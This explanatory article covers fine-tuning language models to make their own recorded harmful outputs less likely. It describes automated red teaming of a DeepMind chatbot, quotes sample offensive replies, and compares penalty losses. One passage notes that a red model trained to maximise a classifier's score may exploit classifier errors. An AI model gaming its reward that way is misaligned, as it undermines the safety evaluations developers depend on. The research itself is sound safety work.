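# Training a language model to make its own recorded harmful outputs less likely

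## The proposal: turning a failed test into a training signal

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given an input, such as a question, it produces an answer, called a completion. Before releasing a model, developers look for inputs that lead it to produce harmful completions, such as insults or other people's phone numbers. Each failed test leaves a record of the input and the harmful completion, which developers can use to train the model to make that completion less likely for that input. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) suggested this use in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, after a large automated test of a chatbot at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but they did not try it.

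### Tokens, likelihood and fine-tuning

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example in which the input is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The software then picks a token, usually at random, weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it picks "all", the model computes new probabilities for the next position, where "the" has a probability of 0.77.

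The likelihood of a completion is the product of its token probabilities. For an input x and a completion y made of n tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The two-token completion "all the" therefore has a likelihood of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Likelihoods shrink fast as completions grow. A completion of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a likelihood of less than one in a million. A harmful answer found in a test is a single draw from an enormous number of possible answers, many of which may differ from it by only a word or two.

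Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network. In ordinary training, the model receives a passage of text, and a loss measures how badly it predicted the next token at each position. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. It is about 0.82 when p is 0.44, about 0.11 when p is 0.9, and zero when p is 1. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data after the main training. To make a completion less likely, developers keep gradient descent but replace the usual loss with a penalty, which is any loss that is high when the unwanted completion is probable.

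Perplexity also matters for judging the result. It is the likelihood of a text, inverted and corrected for length, or p raised to the power −1/n. For "all the" it is about 1.7, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice between 1.7 tokens at each step. Lower perplexity on ordinary text means better prediction, so a rise after fine-tuning is a sign of damage. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, but comparing one model before and after a penalty avoids that problem.

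### How DeepMind collected its failures

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. Earlier projects paid people to write the attacks by hand, which was slow and limited the variety of faults they found. Perez and colleagues automated the work in three steps:

1. A "red" language model writes test inputs.
2. The target model answers each one.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags the harmful answers.

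Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. It acted as a chatbot because every exchange began with a hand-written sample conversation that described it as respectful, polite and inclusive. The red model was also Gopher, prompted with the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone". The researchers sampled from it until they had 500,000 different questions. For the classifier, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. They counted a reply as offensive if the classifier put the probability at 0.5 or above. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the questions, for a total of 18,444 failed tests.

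Many of the questions were innocent, such as what the chatbot would do if it could become invisible. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving a set result, to make the red model better at provoking offence. In its most aggressive form, this raised the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". That is a serious drawback for training on the failures, since thousands of records would be variations on one question. The plain method draws offensive replies less often but yields a more varied collection. It also takes little computing power to repeat. A red model with 7 billion parameters drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, and *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) later described a similar pipeline built from small public models.

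In the blog post that accompanied the study, Perez and colleagues listed four ways to use the failures:

1. Block phrases that occur often in harmful outputs.
2. Find the offensive training text that the model has quoted, and remove it before training future models.
3. Add to the model's prompt an example of the desired behaviour for that kind of input.
4. Train the model to minimise the likelihood of its original harmful output for the given test input.

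The study supplied material for the first two repairs. The classifier flagged 82.2% of the replies that contained "an idiot", which makes the phrase an obvious one to block. The chatbot also repeated a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in its training text. Blocking only filters what the model produces, cleaning the training text helps only later models, and a longer prompt steers the model without changing it. Only the fourth repair changes the parameters of the model that failed, and it works directly from the recorded failure.

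This repair also has the least support in the study. The paper raises it in the closing discussion as something "future work may" attempt. It names unlikelihood training, a penalty first used to reduce repetitive text, as one suitable method, and cites earlier dialogue experiments as grounds for optimism. Elsewhere it suggests using the same method to reduce bias against particular groups. Perez and colleagues did not train the chatbot on any of the 18,444 failures, so their figures show how often its replies were offensive, but not how well the repair works.

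### What counts as an identified failure

An identified failure is a recorded pair of a test input and the harmful completion that the model gave to it. The completion must come from the model under repair, so an insult that a crowdworker or a different model wrote does not qualify, although several of the main experiments on penalties used such text. The source matters because the model may already assign a tiny likelihood to an insult from elsewhere, whereas it has shown that it can produce its own completion. The completion must also be harmful as an answer to that particular input.

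Such a pair contains only a question and a reply. In one of the DeepMind examples, the red model's question was which two things the chatbot loved about it. The chatbot's reply described its partner as friendly and fun to be with, then continued, "Also, you aren't an idiot, unlike some humans." The record includes no good answer to replace this reply. It also doesn't mark the harmful words, so a penalty on the whole completion makes the friendly opening less likely along with the insult.

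Most other training data for chatbots includes a response the model should favor. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, in which each instruction comes with a suitable response, and preference alignment, in which each input comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. An identified failure includes only the rejected answer.

The classifier only estimates whether a reply is harmful, and it can be wrong. One of the replies it flagged with the greatest confidence was about time travel, in which the chatbot expected the world to be much better off if it had killed Hitler as a baby. Some readers will find that offensive, and others will recognise a standard puzzle from ethics classes. If careful reviewers judge the reply harmless, the pair is not an identified failure, however high its score, because the definition requires actual harm. Penalising the reply would then make an acceptable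 answer less likely.

That estimate can be wrong for thousands of replies. The DeepMind classifier agreed with the human labels 84.5% of the time on the conversations used to evaluate it. That figure does not apply to the half-million test questions, because most of them were mild, while the conversations were full of deliberate provocation. Still, if a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, it would add nearly 5,000 false entries, more than a quarter of the 18,444.

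The errors are also systematic. Perez and colleagues found that their classifier rated the red model's questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the classifier's training conversations, the human doing the provoking always spoke first, so it had learned to treat an odd-numbered turn as evidence of offence. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn, the rate fell by a factor of 3.5. More troublingly, Jurafsky and Martin report that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. A penalty based on those flags could train a model to avoid the dialect itself.

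Perez and colleagues consider missed harms worse than false alarms in testing, and they note that a lower threshold catches more harms but also raises more false alarms. False alarms matter more in training, because they make the model less likely to give a good answer, while a missed failure leaves it unchanged. When a classifier raises many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise treating its flags as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. This advice matters even more when the flags will become training data.

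Newer detectors have not removed the problem. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) divides them broadly into classifiers fine-tuned for the task and general language models prompted to judge an answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), which reviews 76 papers on red teaming, includes a cruder test among common evaluators, a search for the wording of a refusal. Such a search would count a harmless but irrelevant reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

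*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the more capable judges on 6,442 samples that people had checked and found that, on adversarial tests, they did only slightly better than chance on average. They also overstated how often attacks succeeded. Much of the apparent success of some popular attacks, including one that tries many variants of a request and keeps the best, came from the judges' false alarms. Any red model that learns to maximise a classifier's score may exploit similar errors, because fooling the classifier earns as much reward as finding a real fault. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models recognise overt harm such as violence more reliably than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A collection of failures about insults is therefore likely to contain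 fewer labelling errors than one about bad investment advice.

Some answers are harmful only in certain contexts, so it helps to define a failure as a pair of input and completion. In a separate test with 100,000 questions about phone numbers, the DeepMind chatbot gave out a number in 3,206 replies. Around 200 of the numbers belonged to helplines. When asked only "Who should I call?", it gave the number of a US suicide hotline. Perez and colleagues count this as a harm because misdirected calls burden the service and delay help for others. The same reply would have been a good one if the user had just described a personal crisis. The definition distinguishes these two cases, but blocking the phrase, the first of the four repairs, would remove the number from both conversations.

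The recorded input must include everything the harm depends on, which in a long conversation means all the earlier turns. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on situations where new information makes a normally safe action harmful, and found that the models often still took the action. A record that left out the new information would pair a harmful completion with an input to which it was a good response.

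Some harms do not fit any pair. When Perez and colleagues asked the chatbot the same questions about many different groups of people, the share of offensive replies varied widely from group to group. Each offensive reply can still be an identified failure, but the inequality cannot, because it is a property of thousands of replies taken together.

Even a correct record doesn't determine what will replace the bad answer, which other answers will change, or what ability the model will lose. Token probabilities must add up to 1, so other completions gain the probability that the penalised one loses, and these may be polite answers, new insults or nonsense. Because every input passes through the same parameters, an update aimed at the bare question about whom to call could improve the answers to similar questions, or it could stop the model from giving the hotline number to the user in crisis.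 The model's grammar and factual knowledge also depend on those parameters, so a penalty strong enough to suppress an insult may damage unrelated answers.

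## How the likelihood of a completion is lowered

A developer with a file of identified failures has to choose a penalty. The options differ in how strongly they lower a token's probability from its current value, and in whether they ever stop lowering it. The unlikelihood loss, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) need only the bad completion. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also needs a better answer to the same input, but is included here because NPO derives from it.

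### Penalising single tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. They first had an ordinarily trained 16-layer model continue passages by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In its continuations, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attributed the repetition to the ordinary training loss, which never singles out a particular wrong token.

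For an unwanted token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − p).

If an unwanted token has probability p, its loss is −log(1 − p), which is the ordinary loss applied to the event that the model picks any other token. It is 2.30 when p is 0.9, about 0.01 when p is 0.01, and zero when p is zero. If several tokens are unwanted at the same position, their losses are added together.

Welleck and colleagues chose the unwanted tokens in two ways. The first used human text, and at each position the loss penalised every token that had already occurred in the passage, except the correct next one. The second used continuations generated by the model, and the loss penalised each token that belonged to a repeated n-gram. They alternated these updates with ordinary training, and fewer than 1,500 updates were enough to reduce repetition substantially.

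The second way resembles the fix the DeepMind researchers later suggested, because both penalise text the model wrote. Repetition is easier to penalise than an insult, though, because a short program can pick out only the repeated tokens, while the record of an insult does not show which words made it harmful.

### Penalising whole replies

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, dealt with that difficulty by penalising everything. For an unwanted reply y to an input x, they added up the loss over all the tokens of the reply:

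−log(1 − p(y₁ | x)) − log(1 − p(y₂ | x, y₁)) − … − log(1 − p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)).

Their unwanted replies were contradictions, such as a speaker who dislikes running and then claims to love it. They took these from an existing collection of sentence pairs rather than sampling them from the model. The pairs came from chat conversations and were labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, was neutral towards it or contradicted it. They applied the penalty to about 110,000 contradicting pairs and used ordinary training on about 310,000 compatible pairs.

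Before this training, the model had a perplexity of 12.5 on contradictions and 36.7 on neutral replies, meaning that it gave contradictions a higher probability. Li and colleagues suspect this was because contradictions reuse many words from the preceding sentence. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, but that of neutral replies only to 39.4. When a neutral reply was compared with a contradiction, the neutral reply had the lower perplexity in 18% of cases before training and 78% after. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

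A perplexity of 12.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.08, and one of 248.9 to about 0.004. A typical token therefore becomes about twenty times less likely, and a ten-token sentence about ten trillion times less likely. The effect was much smaller when the input was a full conversation: the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model preferred the neutral reply in about 70% of cases, up from 37%.

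In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the training made a reply less likely after a statement it contradicted and more likely after a statement it agreed with. After a speaker said "I do not like running though", the perplexity of the reply "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9. After a speaker said "I do like running though", the perplexity of the same reply fell from 26.2 to 3.1. A developer would want this behaviour, because an identified failure is tied to its input. The compatible pairs probably account for much of this result, since they included affirmations of this kind, but Li and colleagues did not report a run with the penalty alone. Their contradiction tests scored sentences that the researchers supplied and did not measure how often the model contradicted itself when it wrote freely.

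### Gradient ascent as a way of reducing risk

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, started from the quantity a developer wants to reduce, which is the chance of a bad reply. Let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a bad reply to x, and 0 otherwise. The expected risk for the input x is then

R = Σ p(y | x) c(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible reply y. When the DeepMind team found that 3.7% of their chatbot's replies were offensive, they were estimating this quantity, averaged over their test questions.

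Gradient descent on R needs the slope of R for every parameter. Together these slopes form the gradient, written ∇R. No computer can add up a sum over every possible reply, but a standard identity turns the sum into something that sampling can estimate. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

∇R = Σ p(y | x) c(x, y) ∇log p(y | x).

Each term now has the factor p(y | x), so the sum is an average over replies sampled from the model. Harmless replies have c = 0 and contribute nothing. The procedure is therefore to sample a reply, ignore it if it is harmless, and take a small step that reduces log p(y | x) if it is harmful. This is called gradient ascent because the step increases the ordinary loss, −log p(y | x), which training normally decreases.

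In early trials, He and Glass found that the model's replies degraded unless they combined the penalty with ordinary training. They therefore alternated each penalty update with an update on a normal example, often at a tenth of the penalty's strength. Later work calls a collection of these normal examples a retain set.

Their two experiments follow the derivation to different degrees. In one, the bad replies were overused ones such as "i don't know", which the model generated afresh as training went on. In the other, which made malicious replies rarer, the researchers wrote a list of insults by hand and searched for inputs to which the model gave those insults a high probability. These insults were not samples from the model, so the formula for ∇R does not strictly apply to them. The program repeated the update for an insult only until its probability fell below a threshold, which partly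 took the place of sampling.

This procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, the oldest policy gradient method in reinforcement learning. REINFORCE samples an output and moves the parameters along ∇log p, multiplied by the reward for that output. When the reward is −1 for a bad reply and 0 for any other, this is exactly the update that He and Glass derived.

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, combined the unlikelihood loss with a policy gradient because a reward needs only a score for the whole text, such as a classifier's toxicity score, and no list of unwanted tokens. They tested this on repetition in GPT-2, a small language model. In greedy continuations, 5.6% of four-token sequences were repeats with the unlikelihood loss alone and 3.2% with the policy gradient alone, though both figures varied widely between runs. Combining the two brought the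 share below 1%, with no real change in perplexity. They subtracted the average reward from each score, so the method also raised the probability of better-than-average texts. They left toxicity to future work.

### When the recorded outputs grow stale

The equivalence with reinforcement learning depends on sampling from the current model. The recorded failures were sampled when the model was tested, so after a few hundred updates they come from an outdated version of it.

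*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters whether training uses fresh samples or recorded answers. Suppose training has reduced how often a model gives a certain bad answer from once in 100 tries to once in 10,000. With fresh sampling, the answer now turns up a hundredth as often, so the average push against it has shrunk by the same factor. If the answer is in a fixed file, it comes up on every pass through the data and gets the full push each time. Training then minimises the average of log p over the recorded answers instead of the expected risk, where p is the model's probability of giving an answer. This average has no lower limit, because log p goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero.

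The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each update by the answer's current likelihood divided by its likelihood when it was recorded. In the example the weight is 0.01, which restores the missing factor. A developer can apply this to an old file if the original model is available to compute the earlier likelihood. Because the likelihood of a long answer is a product of many probabilities, the ratio can become very large for an answer that has grown more likely. Le Roux and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 for bad answers. They proved that the objective is then bounded, and that it becomes unbounded if the weight on bad answers has any minimum above zero.

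They tested this on school mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Correct solutions earned a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and the model then trained on this fixed set once. Without weights, REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its outputs contained no readable answer. With the capped weights, accuracy kept rising. The model had written all the penalised solutions itself, so penalising a model's own completions can still damage it once training has made them unlikely. The model also had correct solutions to learn from, which a file of identified failures lacks.

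A developer could also repeat the test after every round of training and collect new failures. This keeps the samples up to date with the model, but it requires running the whole test each time.

### How hard each loss pushes on a token

The difference between the unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent is easiest to see in the token scores from which the model computes its probabilities. If a token's score rises slightly, its probability p rises at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying this rate by the slope of each loss gives the force with which gradient descent pushes the score down:

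- For the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), the slope is 1/(1 − p), so the force is p.
- For gradient ascent, log p, the slope is 1/p, so the force is 1 − p.

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the first result, and *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) contains the algebra for the second.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Unlikelihood loss | Force | Gradient ascent loss | Force |
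|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |

At a probability of 0.9, the unlikelihood loss pushes nine times as hard as gradient ascent. The two are equal at 0.5, and at 0.01 gradient ascent pushes 99 times as hard. The unlikelihood loss pushes weakly at low probabilities because it is already close to zero, its minimum, and lowering the probability further barely reduces it. With gradient ascent, each division of the probability by ten improves the objective by the same amount, whether from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.01 to 0.001.

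Suppose the other scores stay fixed and each update lowers the unwanted token's score (its logit) by a tenth of the size of the gradient with respect to that score. Gradient ascent then takes about 23 updates to reduce the token's probability from 0.01 to 0.001, while the unlikelihood loss takes about 9,000.

This fading can be a problem. If a chatbot gives out a private phone number once in a hundred conversations, a developer may want to reduce that to one in a million, but the unlikelihood loss has little effect in that range. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability there, but it pushes almost as hard at one in a billion, where a further reduction gains nothing and the updates can still affect other answers, which depend on the same parameters. In practice, gradient ascent needs something else to stop it, such as the threshold that He and Glass used.

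The unlikelihood loss may have a weakness when the unwanted token's probability, p, is close to 1, although its gradient with respect to the token scores stays bounded. The loss lowers the unwanted token's score and raises every other token's score. For each of these other tokens, the size of the gradient is the token's own probability times p/(1 − p). This factor is 99 when p is 0.99, and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* identifies it as a source of instability. But the other tokens' probabilities sum to only 1 − p, so the sizes of their gradients add up to p, which is never more than 1.

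Real training changes scores indirectly, by changing the model's parameters, so an update for one token also shifts scores at other positions and for other inputs. The arithmetic here leaves out those shifts. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies penalties in a similarly simplified model, where training cannot change how the model represents its inputs, and reports that several of the effects found there also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models. The forces are a good guide to which tokens a penalty acts on, but they cannot predict how much damage it does elsewhere.

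### Preference losses, with and without a better answer

DPO is among the most common ways of training a chatbot on human judgements. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for the pairs of chosen and rejected answers used in preference alignment. Training begins from a model whose original version, the reference model, stays frozen for comparison. For any answer, let r be its likelihood under the current model divided by its likelihood under the reference model, so that r is 1 at the start and falls below 1 as the answer becomes less likely. With r₊ for the better answer and r₋ for the worse one, the loss is

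−log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

Its gradient combines two familiar updates, ordinary training on the better answer and gradient ascent on the worse one. Both carry the same weight,

r₋^β / (r₊^β + r₋^β),

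which starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the answers widens. If β is 1, the better answer has not moved and the worse one has become 80 times less likely, the weight is down to about 0.012. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters: when they left it out, the model could degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the better answer can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the worse answer's likelihood falls more.

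An identified failure has no better answer, so DPO cannot use it as it stands. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, removed that requirement. Their aim was unlearning, which means making a model forget particular texts from its training data, and for a text to be forgotten there is likewise no obvious replacement. They deleted the term for the better answer from the DPO loss and rescaled the rest:

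−(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β).

This loss cannot go below zero, which it approaches as r shrinks. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a fading weight,

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

Apart from a factor of two, this weight is the same as the DPO weight when the likelihood of the better answer never changes. It equals 1 at the start, when the current model and the reference model are the same, so the first NPO update is identical to gradient ascent.

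β determines how quickly the weight falls as an answer becomes less likely. With β at 1, an answer that has become 80 times less likely has a weight of about 0.025, so training barely lowers its likelihood further. With β at 0.1, the same answer still has a weight of 0.78, and one that has become a million times less likely has a weight of 0.40. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Readers who know that a team used NPO can therefore infer little about how gentle the penalty was unless they also know β.

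They also proved how quickly each method moves the parameters away from their starting values. Under gradient ascent, the distance grows in proportion to the number of updates. Under NPO, it grows with the logarithm of that number, so the model never stops moving but slows down, and late in training, ten times as many updates add only a fixed amount. The proof covers logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes, and assumes that the examples to be forgotten have little in common with one another. It doesn't extend to language models, although in their experiments a 7-billion-parameter chatbot did collapse under gradient ascent but not under NPO.

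The unlikelihood loss slows down in a similar way. In the rough calculation above, a token's probability p falls in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so log p also changes with the logarithm of that number. With the unlikelihood loss, the slowdown depends on each token's current probability, whereas with NPO it depends on how far the likelihood of the whole completion has fallen since training began.

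### How one token can account for the whole drop

A harmful completion of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a likelihood of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115, so the model produces it about once in 87 tries. If training lowers the probability of one token from 0.8 to 0.01 and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the likelihood of the completion drops 80-fold, to about 0.00014, or once in roughly 6,900 tries.

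Training can make a recorded insult rare by lowering the probability of a single token, yet leave a paraphrase about as common as the insult used to be. If the token was "idiot", most of its probability may have gone to "moron", and the rest of the sentence can continue much as before. The repair would still count as a great success if measured only by the likelihood of the recorded completion.

Training could reach nearly the same figure by lowering the probability of every token. If each fell from 0.8 to 0.64, the likelihood of the 20-token completion would fall 87-fold, and the model would have become more likely to leave the recorded wording at every step. The separate token probabilities, which the model computes anyway, would distinguish these cases, but the likelihood of the whole completion would not.

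The losses also react differently once one token has collapsed:

| Loss | Force on the collapsed token (0.01) | Force on each of the other 19 (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| NPO with β = 1 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

Once one token in a 20-token completion has a probability near zero, gradient ascent pushes hardest on that same token. NPO nearly stops pushing on all the tokens, because its weight depends on the probability of the whole completion, which that one token has already lowered. Only the unlikelihood loss keeps pushing down the other 19, so it is the least likely of the three to leave a model that replaces one token and keeps the rest of the completion.

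Even that pressure is partly misplaced, because the model computes each token's probability given all the earlier tokens of the recorded completion. If the fifth token is "idiot" and its probability has collapsed, the push on tokens six to 20 applies to text that follows "idiot", which the model now seldom writes. Training on those tokens affects what the model writes after "moron" only through parameters shared between the two contexts.

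A stopping rule can have the same weakness. In one version of the test that He and Glass used, training on an insult ended once any one of its words fell below a threshold. They set the threshold at the model's average for ordinary replies, which works out to a probability of about 0.017 for one of their datasets, a set of technical support chats. They also exempted very common words such as "you" and "are" from the penalty, so in "i hate you" it directly lowered only the probability of "hate".

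### The model's own completions and borrowed ones

Text written by people or other models can contain tokens that the model being trained would almost never choose, and the effect of these tokens differs greatly from one loss to another.

Two 20-token insults illustrate the difference between the unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent. The model wrote the first and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.8. The second comes from elsewhere, and the model gives 15 of its tokens a probability of 0.8 and the other five a probability of 0.001. On the second insult, the unlikelihood loss applies almost all of its force to the 15 tokens the model might really say. Gradient ascent applies more than 60% of its force to the other five, even though they already make the model very unlikely to produce the insult.

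*GAW-PO* (2026) describes this imbalance for answers that training makes more likely, where a few surprising tokens dominate the update for the whole answer without a correction. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of that update but doesn't change the size of each token's contribution.

NPO at first gives no protection to completions that were already unlikely, because its weight compares the current model with the original one. The weight starts at 1 for every completion, whether the original likelihood was one in a hundred or one in a trillion, and shrinks only as the likelihood falls below that original value. DPO's weight also ignores the original likelihood at the start, when it is always one half. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that take images as well as text, traces instability in DPO to "easy negatives", bad answers that the model already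 tells apart from good ones. These get a smaller weight, but often not one small enough to stop training from pushing their likelihood down further.

Who wrote a completion is only a rough guide to how likely the model finds it. Li and colleagues penalised contradictions that the model had not written but found more probable than neutral replies, so the unlikelihood loss had probability to reduce. Zhang and colleagues penalised question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written about invented authors, but they had first fine-tuned their chatbot on those pairs, which made it inclined to produce them. A hand-written insult in an unusual style would probably have a low likelihood already, so penalising it would have little effect.

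Experiments on preference training give some support to this account. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that DPO, which lowers the likelihood of bad answers, improved models more than methods that train only on good answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that DPO often works better when the bad answers come from the model being trained. It attributes this to the higher likelihood of those answers, since training against an already improbable answer also lowers the probability of many other answers.

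The thesis tests the explanation by training the model in the ordinary way on both the good and the bad answers before DPO, which raises the likelihood of the borrowed answers. Lowering the likelihood of the bad answers with DPO then did less harm to the rest of the model's output. This is good evidence that the harm depends on how likely the bad answers were before DPO. The method is awkward to use on harmful completions because the developer would first have to teach the model to produce them.

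Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied how the penalty on bad answers affects a model over the course of training. At earlier stages of training, they measured whether each part of the loss was moving the model towards or away from the answers it gave once fully trained. Under NPO, whose loss consists only of the penalty, the penalty moved the model steadily towards its final answers. Under DPO with a fixed set of answers, it did so only late in training, and only for inputs from a different dataset than the training data. Under two reinforcement learning methods that sample fresh answers, it mostly counteracted the effect of training on good answers, which may help the model to keep exploring alternatives.

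The losses also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fresh samples. It still suggests caution in applying DPO results to a penalty used alone, because a penalty can have a different effect when it is combined with good examples.

None of these studies compared a model's own harmful answers with borrowed ones under the same loss. Such a comparison would directly test the DeepMind proposal. The forces on the scores suggest that, with borrowed text, gradient ascent would do more collateral damage and the unlikelihood loss would have less effect of any kind.

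The tokens in the model's own harmful outputs also vary in probability. Sampling picks a token with a probability of 0.01 about once in every hundred chances, so a long answer usually contains a few such unlikely tokens. In a harmful answer, one of them may be the point where a polite sentence turned into an insult. The unlikelihood loss has almost no effect on that token and acts mainly on the fluent, probable words around it.

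## Where the removed probability goes

The probability that a penalised completion loses, its displaced probability, may go to a refusal, to nonsense or to a rewording of the same insult. A short argument gives reason to expect the rewording:

1. The probabilities of all possible completions of an input add up to 1, so when one falls, others must rise.
2. The unlikelihood loss, gradient ascent and NPO name no replacement.
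3. The model's existing preferences therefore decide which completions gain, and a model that has given one harmful answer probably finds similar ones likely too.

The first premise always holds. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes from it that training can only displace probability, and that some of the displaced probability will move to text with the same meaning as the suppressed text. The second premise holds for a penalty used alone, and adding a retain set does not change that, because its answers are for other inputs. The third would be exactly true only if every answer had its own independent score, but language models don't score answers independently.

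### An example with four answers

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a harmful request and gives the original answer a probability of 0.70. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 lowers the original answer's score by 1 − 0.70, or 0.30, and raises the score of each other answer by that answer's own probability. Each probability is then multiplied by e raised to the change in the answer's score, and all four are rescaled to add up to 1.

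| Answer | Before | After one step | After five steps | Original removed, other ratios kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmful answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reworded harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Nonsense | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the result of a simple filter that would draw a new answer whenever the recorded one came up. With this filter, the rewording accounts for two thirds of the answers. Gradient ascent does worse than the filter because it raises the score of a likely answer more than that of an unlikely one. In the first step, 78% of the displaced probability goes to the rewording. After five steps, the recorded answer has almost vanished, but the combined probability of the two harmful answers has risen from 0.90 to 0.93, and refusals have become rarer.

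Stopping earlier would have helped a little, since the harmful total is lowest after three steps, at 0.84. Using the unlikelihood loss or NPO instead would not redirect the probability, because in this simple model they change the scores in the same proportions as gradient ascent. They differ only in step size, and so in how soon they slow down.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out the general case. They took a classifier that computes one score per option from fixed features and applied gradient ascent to option y. For a step of size s, the new probability of any other option i is

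pᵢ′ = pᵢ e^(s pᵢ) / Z,

and that of the penalised option is

p_y′ = p_y e^(−s(1 − p_y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of all the numerators. Z is also the average growth factor, weighted by probability, so an option gains only if its own factor is larger than Z. The penalised option always falls, and the most probable of the others always rises.

The effect on the remaining options depends on how likely the penalised one was. If it was common, as in the example above, its falling score lowers Z below 1 and every other option gains probability. If it was rare, its score hardly affects Z. Z then depends mostly on the rising score of the most likely option, and all the others can lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

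Suppose the penalised answer has a probability of 0.01, another harmful answer 0.90, a refusal 0.07 and nonsense 0.02. One step of size 1 lowers the penalised answer's probability by less than 0.01, but raises the other harmful answer's to 0.96 and cuts the refusal's to 0.03. If the refusal starts at 0.90 instead, the same step makes the model refuse more. It is therefore much safer to penalise a rare harmful answer to a question the model usually handles well than one of many harmful answers to the same question. A file with one reply per question does not show which case applies, but a developer can find out by sampling more replies.

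Ren and Sutherland checked the derivation on a classifier with 50 options. When all the options were about equally likely, the displaced probability spread evenly. When a few options were more likely than the rest, penalising the most likely option raised the probability of the others in that group. Penalising an option with a probability of about 0.00001 instead raised the probability of the most likely option and lowered even that of the others in the group. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

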